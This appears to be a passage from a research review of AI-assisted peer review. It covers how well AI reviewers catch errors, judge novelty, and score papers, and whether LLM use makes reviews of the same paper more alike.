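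Instructions matter nearly as much. Replacing the one-sentence request with detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran code to check the numbers instead of only reading the paper and replying. A general review also covers many things besides errors, and Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a review but did better when asked to look for errors.

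OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis that Nguyen and colleagues planted, but only 47.3% of small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign. Teo and colleagues mapped how the claims in each paper depend on each other, and found that contradictions further from a main claim were detected less often.

Detection rates can also depend on how a catch is counted. Xi and colleagues asked each model for a ranked list of passages that might contain the error. GPT-5 had the right passage among its first three guesses 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1%. Systems that make few comments are at a disadvantage under any such rule. Reviewer3, which picks out a handful of priorities per paper, caught 30% of the errors in Litvak's test. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, it caught 26.5%, while a single prompt to GPT-5.5 caught 59.8%.

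### Errors that nobody planted

Tests with planted errors measure recall only for the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. A language model wrote the errors in most of these tests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that other language models may notice such errors easily. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, but this doesn't show that the errors resemble the mistakes scientists make. Litvak spread errors evenly over many categories and notes that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If the kinds that models miss are also the most common, the 71% figure would be far too high for real papers.

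Testing on errors that authors have admitted avoids part of this problem. Teo and colleagues' system caught more than 70% of planted contradictions in main claims. On papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a mistake, it found only 16.1% of the errors when its criticism had to match the author's explanation exactly, and 26.1% when a similar criticism was enough. For example, one author reported only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system questioned Lemma 9 without naming the flaw, which counted as a catch only under the looser rule.

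The use of real errors explains only part of the drop from 70% to 26%. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the system was built for machine-learning papers. It also reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text, so some of the errors may have been in pages it didn't read.

SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers, all confirmed by authors or retraction notices. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, warns that the papers may contain other, unrecorded errors, so a model can get no credit for a correct finding. Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on the 29 SPOT errors that involve equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and Google's full tool found 26 (89.7%).

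The best result in the original SPOT paper, 21.1%, isn't a fair baseline because SPOT as a whole contains many errors in images, such as duplicated figures, and its grader was stricter. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and one of them checked every grade. With only 29 errors, the tool's true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than SPOT, so its training data may include some of the retraction notices. Teo and colleagues turned off their system's web search to stop it from finding such notices online.

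Even so, this is good evidence that models can find real mathematical mistakes that authors and readers overlooked at first. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that the full tool refuted by constructing a counterexample. The test doesn't show how many false alarms came with the 26 catches, which authors would need to know before relying on the tool.

Collections of real errors are also incomplete, because they contain only mistakes that someone noticed and that the authors or a journal acknowledged. They would not include a false assumption that a whole field shares, and nobody would think to plant one in a paper either.

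Other errors leave no trace in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on research done by AI systems, some of it with hidden methodological failures. Auditors judged 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 81.5% when they had the files from the research process.

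## Whether AI reviewers recognise original work

A paper can contain no errors and still not deserve publication, because someone has already done the work or it adds little. Judging originality involves two tasks. One is to check whether anyone has published the idea before. A model that can search the literature may do this better than a person who remembers only part of it. The other is to judge whether an unfamiliar idea is worth pursuing, which a search can't settle because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Most studies of AI reviewers mix the two tasks, and nearly all use machine-learning papers.

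### How often AI reviews question originality

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, review about 680 papers that ICLR rejected between 2021 and 2024. The researchers compared the models' criticisms with those that area chairs stressed in their metareviews. When an area chair cited a lack of novelty as a weakness, the models did so in only 0.6% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. They often praised the novelty of these papers instead. Even with a prompt to be critical, the harshest model recommended rejecting only 28% of the papers.

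These eight models could not look up earlier work and had only the paper itself, which is written to present the work as original. They are also old by now. The AAAI system could search the web, but the most common complaint about its reviews was still poor judgement of novelty and importance.

LLM-assisted reviews may have a similar gap. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to label what each sentence of a review was about. They compared 9,775 ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews they had identified as LLM-assisted with an equal number from ICLR 2023, written before ChatGPT came out. The LLM-assisted reviews devoted a considerably smaller share of their comments to originality. At NeurIPS the difference was marginal, perhaps because almost all the NeurIPS reviews in the data are of accepted papers.

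The models may not have caused the ICLR difference, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that they did. The two groups of reviews are from different years, and the same study found that ICLR reviews as a whole mentioned originality less after 2023. Reviewers who are unsure of a subject use models more, and they may always have had less to say about originality. LLM-assisted reviews are also longer, and at ICLR they give more space to summary, so the share of comments on originality could fall even if the number did not.

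### Whether search helps current models

Searching should help most with checkable claims. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, extracts each statement about a paper's novelty from a review, searches Semantic Scholar for related papers, and scores how well those papers support the statement. Skepthical's lead on citation errors in astrophysics shows that reading earlier papers clearly helps with a simpler version of this task.

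Judging novelty from the related papers is harder. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models a research idea, the relevant earlier papers and a scoring guide, so they did not have to search for anything. The models still avoided the verdict "not novel" and looked for some new aspect even where there was none. Their reasons often matched the experts', and their scores were off by only about one point on average. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found a similar mismatch in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose reasoning was often sound but whose verdicts tended towards medium novelty. Its method estimates novelty from a model's internal activity during reasoning and gives the model that estimate before it answers. This improved performance by 22% over strong alternatives, which suggests that models detect more about novelty than their verdicts show.

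The most thorough test is *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* by Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (October 2026). It tested six models on ICLR 2026 submissions, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a rating in the top tenth of its area. The less novel ideas met the opposite conditions. Each model read an abstract with the results removed and decided whether the idea was novel enough for a leading conference.

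The table gives the scores for five of the models on ideas by human authors. The score (macro-F1) combines precision and recall. A perfect judge would get 100 and random guessing roughly 50.

| Model | Standard instructions | Without the warning against crediting trivial contributions | With five related abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 80.2 |
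| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 72.6 |

The related abstracts raised two models' scores by about six points and made no significant difference to the other three. The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much, and its effect was hard to predict. Removing one warning raised GPT-5.4's score by ten points and lowered Opus 4.6's by nearly seven. In a version where models chose the more novel of two ideas, merely telling them that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could change their choice on more than half the pairs.

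The search was limited to five abstracts, and a system that read the full papers might gain more. In other respects the test was probably easier than real reviewing, because it used only papers whose originality reviewers agreed on. Papers counted as novel also had to have high overall ratings, so a model could do well by recognising good papers in general.

Models seem to be worse at judging ideas that models wrote. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the judges became less accurate and less stable when comparing the novel human ideas with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check that the human ideas were more novel, a computer science professor assessed 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, while Opus 4.6 had chosen wrongly on 25 of them. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty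 Assessment*, got a similar result with research questions. AI judges consistently rated model-written questions as highly novel, and human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or closely tied to one source paper, and the judges often missed this unless asked about it.

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested an AI novelty scorer on 98 research ideas in language processing, half of them AI-generated, that experts had already rated. The scorer agreed with the experts about as well as in an earlier study, where the correlation was 0.42 between model and human and 0.41 between two humans. But the scorer was compared with a combined score from several experts, which is less noisy than one person's score, so the result doesn't show that it matches an individual expert. Also, with 98 ideas, a measured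 correlation near 0.4 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model's novelty scores can correlate moderately with experts' scores across a set of ideas even when its verdict on a single idea depends on the prompt. Such scores may be good enough for comparing large groups of ideas, but they are a weak basis for telling an author that a paper lacks originality.

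### Scores, citations and disruption

Later citations of a paper offer a way to judge its reviewers without relying on other reviewers. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models score papers submitted mostly to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. They then compared these scores with those of human reviewers and with the papers' later outcomes.

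The models agreed poorly with the reviewers. The best correlation was 0.15, but the five models in that test saw only the title, abstract and keywords of 26,391 papers, while the reviewers had the full text. Giving models the full text did not bring them much closer to the reviewers, because they heavily inflated their scores, averaging between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10. On papers that reviewers had scored 3 or lower, the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points. Defining each score and asking for more reasoning cut the average error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 1.9 to 1.1 points on a sample of 339 papers.

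For the later outcomes they used four measures:

- *Citations* are the number a paper received in its first five years.
- *Conventionality* is based on the reference list. For each pair of journals that a paper cites, it compares how often other papers cite the two together with how often they would by chance. A high median across the pairs means the paper draws on familiar combinations.
- *Novelty* uses the same calculation but takes the value at the tenth percentile, which reflects the paper's most unusual pairs. A low value means high novelty.
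- *Disruption* depends on whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on.

The formula for disruption is

$$D = \frac{n_p - n_b}{n_p + n_b + n_r}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_b$ the number that cite both, and $n_r$ the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, then D is 0.2. The highest possible value is 1, for a paper that entirely displaces its sources, and the lowest is −1.

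| Correlation of review scores with | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Conventionality | −0.13 | about 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Novelty | −0.10 | about 0.04 to 0.10 for most |
| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |

Akella and colleagues suggest that the models may favour work that combines familiar elements. The conventionality and disruption figures fit this suggestion. So does the novelty row if the correlations use the raw values, in which low means novel. Otherwise, that row seems to contradict it.

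All of these correlations are weak, and there are two reasons to doubt the comparison with human reviewers. The first is how the papers were chosen. The researchers say the set contained highly cited papers that reviewers had rated well, highly cited papers that reviewers had missed, and less cited papers that reviewers had rated highly. It left out papers that reviewers rated poorly and that then got few citations, where the low scores were right. That would make the human scores look less predictive than they are.

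The other is memory, which Guo also found to be a problem with decided papers. The papers here were years old when the models were trained, so a model may have scored a paper highly because its training data included hundreds of others that cited the paper.

The measures also have limits. Citations favour incremental work in busy fields, and unusual work often takes longer than five years to be recognised. Conventionality and novelty are measured from a paper's reference list, so a new idea with ordinary references looks conventional. Disruption also depends on citation habits, and a good paper in a crowded field can score near zero because many other papers cite its sources.

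### Why a model might favour familiar work

A language model learns by predicting the next words of existing text, so it assigns higher probability to text that resembles its training data. If this influences its review scores, papers that follow their field's usual pattern will have an advantage. Developers also train models on human ratings, which could pass on the raters' preferences. And because the training data contains many arguments for established methods and few or none for a new one, a model will defend the established method more easily.

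This is consistent with models' tendency to call too many ideas novel, because a model can describe an idea as new and still give a higher score to a paper that takes the standard approach.

There is some evidence against a preference for familiar ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system that predicts which of two AI research ideas will work better in experiments. It was about as accurate when the newer idea was better as when the older one was. This is only a partial test, because a newer idea is not necessarily an unusual one. Bias can also come from the prompt rather than from training. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites a study in which prompts that weren't neutrally worded made a model's scores favour one research paradigm.

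### Human experts also mark down novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard medical list. The team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles.

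The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustment for topic, the author's record and features of the proposal such as its length. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) similarly found that panels choosing research and development projects gave the most money to those of intermediate novelty.

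The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the difference was only 0.25 points and not statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove differences in quality that would otherwise hide the penalty, and adding more did not change the result. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have less promise on average. They did assign proposals to reviewers at random, so they have firmer evidence that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by about a point across the full range.

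A model that marks down unusual work may be no worse than the human reviewers it assists. In the figures from Akella and colleagues, human scores also fell slightly as disruption rose. But one model could apply the same preference to thousands of papers, whereas human reviewers differ from each other.

### What would show a bias against novelty

One test for bias against original work would have a model and several experts score the same papers, all published after the model's training data ends. If the model's scores fell further below the experts' as papers became more novel, the model would have that bias relative to the experts. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* similarly defines topic bias as scores that are high or low relative to those of human experts. This novelty test would miss any bias that the model shares with the experts.

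Detecting a bias that human and AI reviewers share requires data on how papers later fared. If novel papers turn out better on average than conventional papers given the same score, the reviewer, human or AI, has been too hard on novel work. If they turn out equally good, low scores for novel papers are accurate. Researchers would have to record the models' scores now and wait more than five years, because the training data of a later model might include how the papers fared.

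## Whether reviews of one paper are becoming more alike

A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. If both have consulted the same language model, they may notice the same things, which makes their reviews less independent. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening comes from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, with a little from journals in medicine, biology, physics and geoscience.

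A short calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of catching a particular flaw, which is about the share of major errors that the *BMJ* reviewers caught. If they work independently, all three miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), so at least one catches it 66% of the time. Now suppose that in a fraction *c* of cases the three act as one reader, for instance because they all took their criticisms from the same model. If *p* is each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is

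$$c\,p + (1-c)\left(1-(1-p)^3\right)$$

If *p* is 0.3, the panel catches the flaw 55% of the time when *c* is 0.3. When *c* is 1, it catches the flaw 30% of the time, so three reviews catch it no more often than one. Nobody has measured *c* for real reviewers, but researchers can measure how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem.

### Counting shared criticisms

In November 2026, Gusev did this for about 510,000 reviews of 157,000 papers. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each review separately and listed its criticisms, copying the reviewer's words for each. A criticism was one problem that the authors could answer with one fix or one reply. Luna then received the lists for all reviews of a paper and grouped the criticisms that stated the same problem. Requests for comparisons with other methods counted as the same problem only if they asked for the same rival method.

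The critique overlap of two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review that raised fewer:

$$o(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,\,|B|)}$$

If one review raises five problems, the other raises eight, and they have two in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. Gusev averaged this over all pairs of reviews of a paper and then over papers.

In the listing step, Luna's quotations matched 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms that people had already identified in 218 reviews of Nature-family papers. The grouping step has no human check, but Gusev had three other models repeat the whole procedure on a sample of papers. Overall overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model, so the exact percentages below deserve little weight. But all four models found that overlap at ICLR rose from 2026 to 2027, by 7.0 to 9.6 percentage points on this sample.

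### The rise at ICLR

| ICLR year | Critique overlap | Problems per review | Different problems in three reviews | New problems in a third review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10.8% | 7.1 | 19.8 | 6.17 |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 6.9 | 19.4 | 6.11 |
| 2025 | 9.1% | 7.2 | 20.3 | 6.38 |
| 2026 | 12.0% | 7.2 | 19.9 | 6.12 |
| 2027 | 21.3% | 7.3 | 19.0 | 5.46 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the reviews for those years come from the discussion period and the earlier ones are final versions. Between those two years, overlap nearly doubled, with two reviewers sharing 1.1 problems on average in 2027, up from 0.6. The loss to authors was proportionally smaller, since a third review added 11% fewer new problems and most of what a third reviewer writes is still new.

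Ecologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can estimate how many problems a paper contains. If two reviewers each find about 7.2 problems and have 0.61 in common, the paper should contain roughly 7.2 × 7.2 / 0.61, or 85, problems. The same calculation for 2027 gives about 49. Reviewers were probably drawing on a narrower range of problems, since papers are unlikely to have lost two-fifths of their problems in a year.

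Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025. Among accepted papers at ICML, it rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, but this rise is harder to interpret because ICML changed both its review form and its policy on language models between those years.

ICLR also changed its review form for 2027, replacing the field for weaknesses with one for "critical weaknesses", which could have led reviewers to concentrate on the same main problems. Forms do affect overlap. In 2023, ICLR had a separate field on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and deleting its contents lowered that year's overlap by 1.1 points. But if reviewers had kept to the critical problems in 2027, one would expect them to have listed fewer, and they did not. The new wording probably explains at most a small part of the 9.3-point rise in overlap, though Gusev did not test this.

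### How much of the rise goes with language models

Gusev ran the detector MELD over the reviews and sorted each pair by how many of the two it flagged.

| Pair of ICLR reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both flagged | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

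If overlap had risen for every pair as much as it did for pairs with no flagged review, the total rise would have been 3.7 points. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews. This split doesn't show that language models caused the 5.6 points or that they had no part in the 3.7.

Most of the rise in overlap happened because every kind of pair became more alike, especially pairs in which MELD flagged both reviews. The growth in flagged reviews accounts for a smaller part. If the mix of pairs had stayed as it was in 2026, overlap would still have reached about 18.9%. Pairs may have become more alike because newer models are more consistent about which problems they find, or because more reviewers are letting a model supply the criticisms as well as the wording. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

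Comparing different papers can mislead, because a paper with one glaring flaw will get similar reviews whoever writes them. So Gusev also compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, using papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Flagged pairs overlapped more than unflagged pairs, by 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, 4.5 points at ICLR in 2026 and 2027, 4.7 points at NeurIPS and 4.0 points at ICML. A regression that also used papers with three reviews put the 2026 and 2027 ICLR gap at 7.7 points, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size is uncertain.

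Gusev tested two ways this gap could be an artefact. The first is that reviews in the same AI style might be easier for Luna to match even if their content differs. Gusev had Luna rewrite two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from before ChatGPT, keeping their content. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, which is too little to explain the gap.

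The other worry is that MELD flags reviewers who write conventional reviews and would raise common criticisms anyway. If so, reviews with high MELD scores should also have overlapped more before ChatGPT. To test this, Gusev took reviews for ICLR 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. Pairs of flagged reviews did not overlap noticeably more than other pairs in any year, and in 2020 they overlapped 3.3 points less. With the second detector, GigaCheck, as with MELD, flagged pairs overlapped more than other pairs at all three conferences.

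Overlap also rose among reviews that MELD did not flag, even in papers with no flagged reviews, where it went from 10.3% to 14.3%. MELD misses most reviews that a model has only polished, but polishing hardly changes overlap, so it is unlikely to explain this rise. Gusev speculates that some reviewers get their criticisms from a model and write them up in their own words, which no text detector could catch. This is plausible, since about a quarter of the surveyed ICML reviewers under the permissive policy had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions. But the new form could also have contributed, as could changes unrelated to language models.

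### Journals

Journals show a similar but less consistent trend. From 2019–2023 to 2026, overlap rose by 5.8 points at F1000, a group of platforms that publish reviews openly, and by 2.5 points at the PLOS journals. It did not rise at *BMC Medicine* up to 2025, although MELD flagged about a sixth of that journal's recent reviews.

Across all five sources pooled, two flagged reviews of the same journal paper overlapped 5.4 points more than two unflagged ones. Few journal papers have four reviews, so this figure comes from a regression on 2,228 papers with both flagged and unflagged reviews. The gap was clear at F1000, PLOS and the geoscience publisher Copernicus, but the intervals for *BMC Medicine* and SciPost included zero. At journals that publish reviews as they come in, a later reviewer may have read an earlier review, so the level of overlap is hard to compare with a conference's.

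### What the models look at

Reviewers who use models may also converge because the models direct them to the same parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 800 recent papers from ICLR and three language-processing conferences, all with appendices of at least 15 pages. They used a one-line prompt to ask two current models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) for reviews in the conference's style. Then they had each model name the section that each of its criticisms came from.

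For ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of criticisms in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. The share was below 30% with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, so this heavy use of the appendix is mostly found in newer models. It appeared whether the researchers used the chat website, a coding agent or direct access to the model.

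The 62% figure overstates how much the models focus on appendices. Only 14% of their criticisms rested on the appendix alone, compared with 4% for people. Their other criticisms that used an appendix compared it with the main text, often to point out a mismatch. One model noted that an equation weighted a term by one quantity while two appendices gave the weight as 1.0, with no explanation. Few human reviewers have time for that kind of check, which can catch real errors. Ghosh and colleagues did not assess whether the criticisms were right.

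The habit now seems to be showing up in submitted reviews. The share of criticisms involving the appendix stayed between 6% and 11% from around ICLR 2020 through ICLR 2026, then jumped to 27.6% for 2027. This allows a rough check on the detectors. If people's criticisms still involve the appendix 8.4% of the time and models' criticisms 62% of the time, then models supplied about 36% of the criticisms in the 2027 reviews, because 0.64 × 8.4 + 0.36 × 62 is about 27.7. That estimate is between GigaCheck's 17% and MELD's 63%, but the 8.4% and 62% come from different papers, and reviewers probably don't copy a model's list at random.

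The models' attention to the appendix comes at the expense of other parts. Human reviewers focused their criticism on the first five pages, where authors set out their problem, core idea and method, while the models almost never criticised the opening. Human reviewers also often complained that important material was buried in the appendix. Presentation made up 32% of their appendix-related criticisms, compared with 2% of the models'.

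Gusev's categories show a similar shift in real reviews over time. From ICLR 2020–2022 to ICLR 2027, complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms to 10%, and complaints about typos from 6% to 1%. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests for more statistical rigour from 2% to 7%. The drop in typo complaints matters little, but if no reviewer examines a paper's framing, a weak motivation can go unchallenged.

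### Similar texts and similar scores

Critique overlap is a recent measure. Baumann and colleagues used embeddings instead. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. For a paper with *m* reviews, the average similarity between them is

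$$\text{IntraSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

A companion measure, InterSim, is the average similarity between reviews of different papers. High InterSim suggests that reviewers write much the same thing whichever paper they are reviewing.

In real reviews, the difference between AI and human text was small. Among the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, those that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated had an average InterSim of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the others. Comparing only reviews of similar length cut the gap by about half. These figures concern reviews of different papers, so they don't show whether two AI-generated reviews of the same paper agree.

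The difference was much larger in a simulation, where Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers:

| Average similarity | ICLR reviews | Simulated AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The simulated reviews repeated stock phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, and "if not, can you comment on" appeared in 13.3% of GPT-5.1's. In the real ICLR reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated, no phrase of that length appeared in more than 0.8%.

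The simulation used a single detailed prompt that fixed the format, and its reviews ran to more than 1,300 words, over twice the length of real ones. Real reviewers choose their own models and prompts, and many edit the result. The simulation therefore shows roughly what would happen if a conference ran the same system on every paper. The smaller figure from the real reviews is a better guide to ICLR 2026.

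Another weakness of embeddings is that two reviews can resemble each other in topic and tone without raising the same problem, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. When Gusev embedded whole ICLR reviews, reviews of the same paper had been growing more similar every year since 2020, well before ChatGPT, but the similarity barely changed from 2026 to 2027, when critique overlap jumped.

Other studies of generated reviews nevertheless agree with the simulation. Gusev cites *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou et al., 2026), which found that AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. *Sem-Detect* (2026) uses this similarity to detect AI reviews. It analyzes a review's claims as well as its style, because different models tend to make similar claims about a paper, while people make more claims that are unique.

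How a system is built also affects how much its reviews vary. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures diversity as one minus the average similarity of three reviews of the same paper. Human panels scored 0.43, the best AI system 0.31, and other AI agents up to 0.25. Models trained specifically to write reviews scored 0.01 or 0.02, so running one three times would give an author almost the same review each time. Combining models from different companies gives more variety, as when eleven systems together caught 93 of Litvak's 100 planted errors.

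Scores show the same pattern. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and an average correlation of 0.15 with those of human reviewers. An AI score agreed with a person's about as well as another person's did, since the correlation between two human reviewers was 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across ICLR. But because the two models agreed more with each other, a second AI score added less to the first than a second human score would have.

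Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the scores in submitted reviews predicted ICLR's decisions. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. For papers with both kinds of review, this was 82% using the human scores, 71% using those in AI-generated reviews, and 88% using both. These results are partly explained by the fact that the area chairs who made the decisions had read all the reviews and may have discounted those that looked AI-written. Still, the results suggest that AI-generated reviews were not simply noise.

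Newer models may rank papers better than earlier ones. Guo had current models estimate where ICLR 2027 papers stood among all submissions, and compared the estimates with the average score from two human reviewers. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's estimates correlated with that average at 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's scores. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. The uncertainty range for each difference just includes zero, so the cautious reading is that these models rank papers about as well as another human reviewer would, and perhaps better.

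Their ratings, however, hardly vary. On ICLR's four-point scale, Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. Three such reviews would agree almost perfectly but give an area chair almost no help in deciding which papers to accept.

### Reviewers trained on AI reviews

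ICLR publishes its reviews, and developers train models on public text, so AI-written reviews can end up in the training data of later AI reviewers. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then used it to write reviews of ICLR 2024 papers. Next they trained four versions of the model further on 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were the model's own. All four versions reviewed the same 2,000 papers, which were not used in training.

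The version trained only on generated reviews used a narrower range of ratings than the one trained only on official reviews. It gave 40.0% of papers a 6, compared with 33.4% for the other version, and 11.2% a 3, compared with 20.1%. The embeddings of three reviews it wrote of the same paper were about 11% closer together, and this narrowing grew steadily with the share of generated reviews. Its reviews of different papers were about 5% less spread out, and most of that change appeared once generated reviews made up a third of the mix. In one example, the version trained on official reviews listed several distinct weaknesses of a paper on video generation, while the version trained on generated reviews repeated that the novelty was limited and the results were "not convincing enough".

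Ho and colleagues then ran a second round of training. Models that had already trained on some generated reviews lost more variety when they trained on generated reviews again. But when the second round used only official reviews, the models with and without earlier exposure ended up about equally varied. This suggests that fresh human reviews can undo much of the loss, which is mildly reassuring. But developers would still need to be able to get human reviews, and even the official 2024 reviews probably contained some AI text.

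They also tried to restore variety without retraining the model, by adjusting its internal activity in the direction that separates official reviews from generated ones. This made reviews of different papers slightly more varied but reviews of the same paper even more alike.

The experiment shows that the loop can narrow judgments, but not how much this effect matters for the models that reviewers use. Those models are far larger, and peer reviews are a tiny part of their training data. The result applies most directly to specialised reviewing models, which developers train on collections of reviews.

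### When agreement is a good sign

Reviewers who all report the same flaw may be right. If a proof is wrong, nearly every reviewer on an ideal panel would say so. Reviewers who get better at finding a paper's worst problems should agree more, and that should not count against them. Some of the variety in human reviews comes from mistakes and differences in taste, and losing that variety does no harm.

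Better reviewing could explain some of the rise at ICLR, but if reviewers had each been finding more of the real problems, the number of different problems per panel would normally have gone up. It fell from 19.9 to 19.0, while the number per review hardly changed. Reviewers could still have replaced trivial complaints with important ones that they all noticed, and Gusev did not measure whether the shared criticisms were correct or important. To settle this, subfield experts would have to rate shared and unshared criticisms without knowing which were which.

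Agreement is also dangerous when the criticism is wrong, because an area chair who sees the same objection in three reviews will reasonably treat it as confirmed. Suppose a reviewer makes a certain false objection on 10% of papers. Three independent reviewers would all make it on one paper in a thousand, but three who copy it from the same model can all make it on one in ten. Models' flags about mathematics in clean papers were often false, so this could easily happen to a correct proof.

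In reply to people who say that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent anyway, Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread over many people with different backgrounds, so they partly cancel out when a chair combines the reviews. They add that models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, which don't cancel, and that authors who learn to rewrite a paper to please one model may please the others as well. The argument is sound but incomplete, because human reviewers in one field also share training, fashions and blind spots, and nobody has measured how much of their error cancels.

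### One AI reviewer among people

The case for AI reviewers is strongest when a panel has only one AI reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, while two human reviewers shared only about 3%. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer shared far fewer than two AI reviewers did, so replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer left the panel almost as varied as before.

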